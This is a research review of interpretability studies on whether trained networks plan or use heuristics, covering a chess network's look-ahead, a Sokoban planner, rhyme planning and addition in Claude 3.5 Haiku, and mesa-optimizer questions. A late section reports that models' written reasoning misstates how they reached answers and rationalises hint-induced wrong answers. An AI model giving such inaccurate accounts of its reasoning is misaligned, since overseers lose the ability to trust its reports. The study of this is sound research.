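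## Planning and heuristics found inside trained game players and language models

If the compression argument is right, a network trained on a hard enough task will contain a compact search procedure. Vendrov expected rules of thumb instead. Researchers have found both in trained networks, sometimes in the same network.

### How researchers look for a plan

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, such as the move a chess player should make two turns later. But the probe may be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, so researchers compare it with the same probe trained on a network with random weights or on the raw input. The network may also contain the information without using it. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They can set an activation to zero (ablation),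 replace it with its value from another input (patching), or add a vector associated with a concept (steering).

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it first identifies the state as Texas. If it does, replacing Texas with California inside the model should change the answer. They suppressed the features for Texas (internal components that respond to that concept) and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does take the intermediate step, though the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

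### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without that program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers, and it proposes a move after a single pass.

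In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should already represent the rook's move to h4 when it chooses the knight's move. To find positions where this was likely, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the changed square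 and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect at any square averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

A single attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues deleted that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

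These results come from positions chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The study also followed only one line of play, so it didn't show that the network compares alternatives, which is what Jenner and colleagues mean by search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

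Leela's architecture has no loop, since each of its 15 layers has its own weights. Leela is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a network can't learn to look ahead if it must learn each step separately. But it was trained to imitate the results of an external search guided by an earlier network, so looking ahead was a good way to match its training targets. We can't infer much from its success about whether a bias toward compact solutions would have led it to look ahead without such targets.

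### When caution overrides the calculation

Correctly predicting that Leela would look ahead would not have been enough to predict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations at each layer to see which move it would output if it stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. In 87.3% of these, the solution involved a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead, even in some positions where it could have forced checkmate in two.

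Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. They then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safe positions was sometimes useful.

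To check whether training had taught the network the wrong answers, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the 8,648 puzzles. The search favored the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training objective would have favored the solution if these positions had come up. They think the network learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary games and applied it to positions where it was inappropriate.

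Leela therefore combines the look-ahead that the compression argument might lead us to expect with the rules of thumb that Vendrov expected. Someone could correctly predict the network's algorithm (the third level of prediction) even if they were wrong about its answers (the second level).

### A planner for pushing boxes

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search program. The network behaved like a planner and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

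Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a game-playing agent was really planning, because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. They required a planner to form sequences of possible actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

Before training any probes, the researchers proposed two facts that the network might record about every square. One was whether the agent would step onto it, and from which direction. The other was whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. A probe given only the 32 activations at one square in one layer predicted both facts far more accurately than one given the visible board. The predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent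 still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, these routes became more accurate.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares directions from the trained probes with directions from random probes.

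| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence for evaluation, the second requirement, is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the agent began with an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one.

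In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm from the weights of a similar network. The network stores 96 grids of numbers, each with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will move off it in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the plan is mostly in the 59.

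The network builds the plan in four steps:

1. It starts short pieces of path beside the boxes and targets.
2. Small filters extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to continue straight and turn only when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a piece of path and erase it, so that another route can replace it.
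4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

The filters also encode some of the rules of the game. The filter for moving right activates the square on the right, which is where a box would end up. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, although they had trained it only on 10 by 10 boards. They did this by multiplying the strength of the extension filters by 1.4. They also found the same kinds of filter in four other networks trained from different random starts, which suggests that this part of the mechanism depends little on the particular training run.

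Taufeeque and colleagues regard this network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. That is reasonable if "search" includes growing several partial routes and suppressing the worse ones, but it is less clear whether the network has a separately represented objective of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the values along a route don't encode its length. The network favors shorter routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Part of what looks like a goal is therefore built into how the planner works.

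The planner is general within Sokoban. Bush's agent could plan on levels with extra boxes and revise its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. There is no evidence that it could plan in another game without further training.

The architecture also supplied much of what makes the procedure compact. The network applies the same layers three times per move and carries its memory over to the next, so it had a loop from the start. Because it also uses the same filters on every square, it had to learn only once what happens when the agent pushes a box to the right. An ordinary feedforward network might have had to learn this separately for many squares.

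Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network, which has no recurrent loop, and in an agent trained to play a small version of PacMan. If the evidence for the residual network holds up under the same tests, planning in Sokoban doesn't require a loop, though reusing the same filters at every position on the board may still be important. The researchers leave open whether an ordinary agent could learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

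### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming poetry, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line, although it writes one word at a time and could wait until then to look for a word that fits. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

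Suppressing the features for "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the other poems or their method missed the plan. The method replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation, and it gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

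Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method to look for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they took the average activations at the end of lines with the second rhyme and subtracted the average for the first. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

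Maar and colleagues also tested whether the model chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply a new final word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even with only the rest of the second line to work from. The models also planned their answers to simple questions. When the researchers changed the planned answer from a word like "eye" to one like "heart", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

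This is a limited kind of planning, in which the model represents a destination and chooses words that lead towards it. Neither study shows it comparing complete lines. The destination resembles the changeable goal that Wentworth expected, because replacing it redirects the words that follow. The evidence is less favourable to Wentworth's other expectation, that one general procedure would serve many kinds of goal. In the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, two attention heads accounted for between 59% and 93% of the effect on rhyming in four examples, but they contributed little to planning answers. This looks more like a collection of special methods, although the two kinds of planning may share parts that the researchers haven't found.

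Each time the model writes another word, attention lets it read what it stored at the end of the first line, so it can plan this way without an internal loop.

### Addition by partial rules

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a memorised rule, rather than by the short, exact procedure that people learn at school. One set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another applies the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate limits the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

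*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, describes language models as solving arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual neurons by the partial rules they follow, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range or contains a certain pattern of digits. No single rule has to determine the whole answer, because many rules together make the same candidate answer more likely.

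Such rules can still be fairly general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year of an academic citation. The journal's numbering started from 1959, so volume 36 was dated 1995. The model therefore reused an addition rule in text that had no plus sign. A network's mechanism can be a collection of heuristics and still be more compact than a table of memorised answers.

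Small networks trained only on modular addition often learned a single method based on waves. A language model, by contrast, has to predict all kinds of text, and a method that is slightly inefficient for addition may need little extra machinery if the model already has the parts for other purposes. To predict which method it will use, we would need to know what else it has learned.

### The same predictions without the same understanding

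Good predictions don't show that a network has learned the law behind what it predicts. Astronomers could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict its position before Newton explained orbits by gravity. A network trained on planetary paths might similarly learn regularities in the paths without representing the forces.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, proposes a test for this difference, with planetary orbits as an example. Researchers repeatedly fit the trained model to small artificial data sets and study how it extends each one to new cases. If the model has learned Newtonian mechanics, its extensions should tend to obey Newton's laws. If it has learned only how to continue familiar orbits, it may extend the data differently.

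This test measures the inductive bias a model has after its original training. It can therefore distinguish between models that predict equally well, but it doesn't identify the circuit responsible. A model could pass by using many rules that together approximate Newton's laws. A failure would be evidence that the model had learned to predict accurately without learning the compact underlying law, at least in a form it could apply to a new task.

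A network may also compute a simple function in an untidy way, as did the network that drew the left and right halves of a skull separately. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce such arrangements. In a "fractured" representation, something the network could represent once is split into redundant pieces. These pieces also become entangled with unrelated ones, so changing one behaviour disturbs another that should be independent.

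If this hypothesis is right for large systems, there is less reason to infer a compact mechanism from a simple function. Kumar and colleagues also question the common belief that internal representations improve as networks get larger. But the orderly planner in Sokoban shows that reinforcement learning can produce a reusable procedure when the architecture suits the task.

### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

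AI agents in 2026 can pursue a goal through a long series of actions, correct their mistakes, and try another method when one fails. This makes it less plausible that they only repeat memorised answers, but we can't infer the mechanism from the behaviour alone. Researchers saw the Sokoban network behave like a planner in 2019, but still needed probes and interventions to find out whether it planned internally.

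Some of the search may also take place outside the network. Leela's full engine, for example, uses an external program to explore continuations. With enough search, the engine finds many of the winning moves that the network alone rejects. Similarly, an agent built on a language model usually includes software that runs the model repeatedly, stores notes, and returns the results of its actions. Someone who saw only the agent's successes couldn't tell how much of the planning the model had done within a single pass.

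Written reasoning shows some of the intermediate steps, but it isn't a reliable account of the mechanism. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the units and carrying the one, but the researchers saw it use the same estimate and partial rules as before. Maar and colleagues also cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which hints led models to wrong answers, which the models then justified in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models trained to reason at length. In such cases, the model may have settled on its answer before writing the argument for it.

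A reasoning model's written steps may still be useful. Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models with Leela because both can guide a search through many possible continuations. To find out whether a model depends on a written step, researchers could change that step and see whether the later steps and the answer change accordingly. Even if they do, the model could still be using heuristics in its weights to generate and evaluate each step.

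Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. The evidence from poems doesn't settle this, because a model can choose a rhyme in advance without any aim that lasts beyond the poem.

### Testing whether simplicity is the cause

Finding a planner in a trained network doesn't show why training produced it. In Sokoban, planning helps an agent solve levels it has never seen, so training could have produced it simply because it improves performance. The agent's architecture also made planning easier to represent, and Leela's training targets came from a search. None of these explanations requires a preference for simplicity. Researchers also looked for planning where they had reason to expect it, so we can't infer from their successes how often other networks plan.

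A proper comparison would need two mechanisms that do equally well in training. Researchers could start with a network that plans in Sokoban and try to build a second one that makes the same moves on every training level but uses rules of thumb. They would have to confirm by intervention that the second network didn't contain a hidden planner. They could then compare the two by weight norm, by the volume of nearby weight settings that preserve each network's behaviour, and by any other simplicity measure they wanted to test. They would have to make this comparison before training the main set of networks.

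They could then train several hundred new networks, varying the strength of weight decay or another setting that changes the preference for the chosen kind of simplicity. Examining so many networks would be practical because Taufeeque and colleagues have a simple automatic method for labelling the parts that store routes. Suppose planners appeared in 20% of runs with little weight decay and 80% of runs with more, while the networks fitted the training levels equally well. If the planner also had the smaller weight norm, this would be good evidence that a preference for small weights helped to produce planning.

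If the share of planners rose only when planners solved more training levels, performance would explain the rise better than simplicity. Weight decay could also affect the shares by changing how quickly different mechanisms develop, so the researchers would need to train the networks long enough to see whether the shares settled. They should also repeat the experiment with networks that can't reuse their layers, because planning may be the compact solution only for networks that can.
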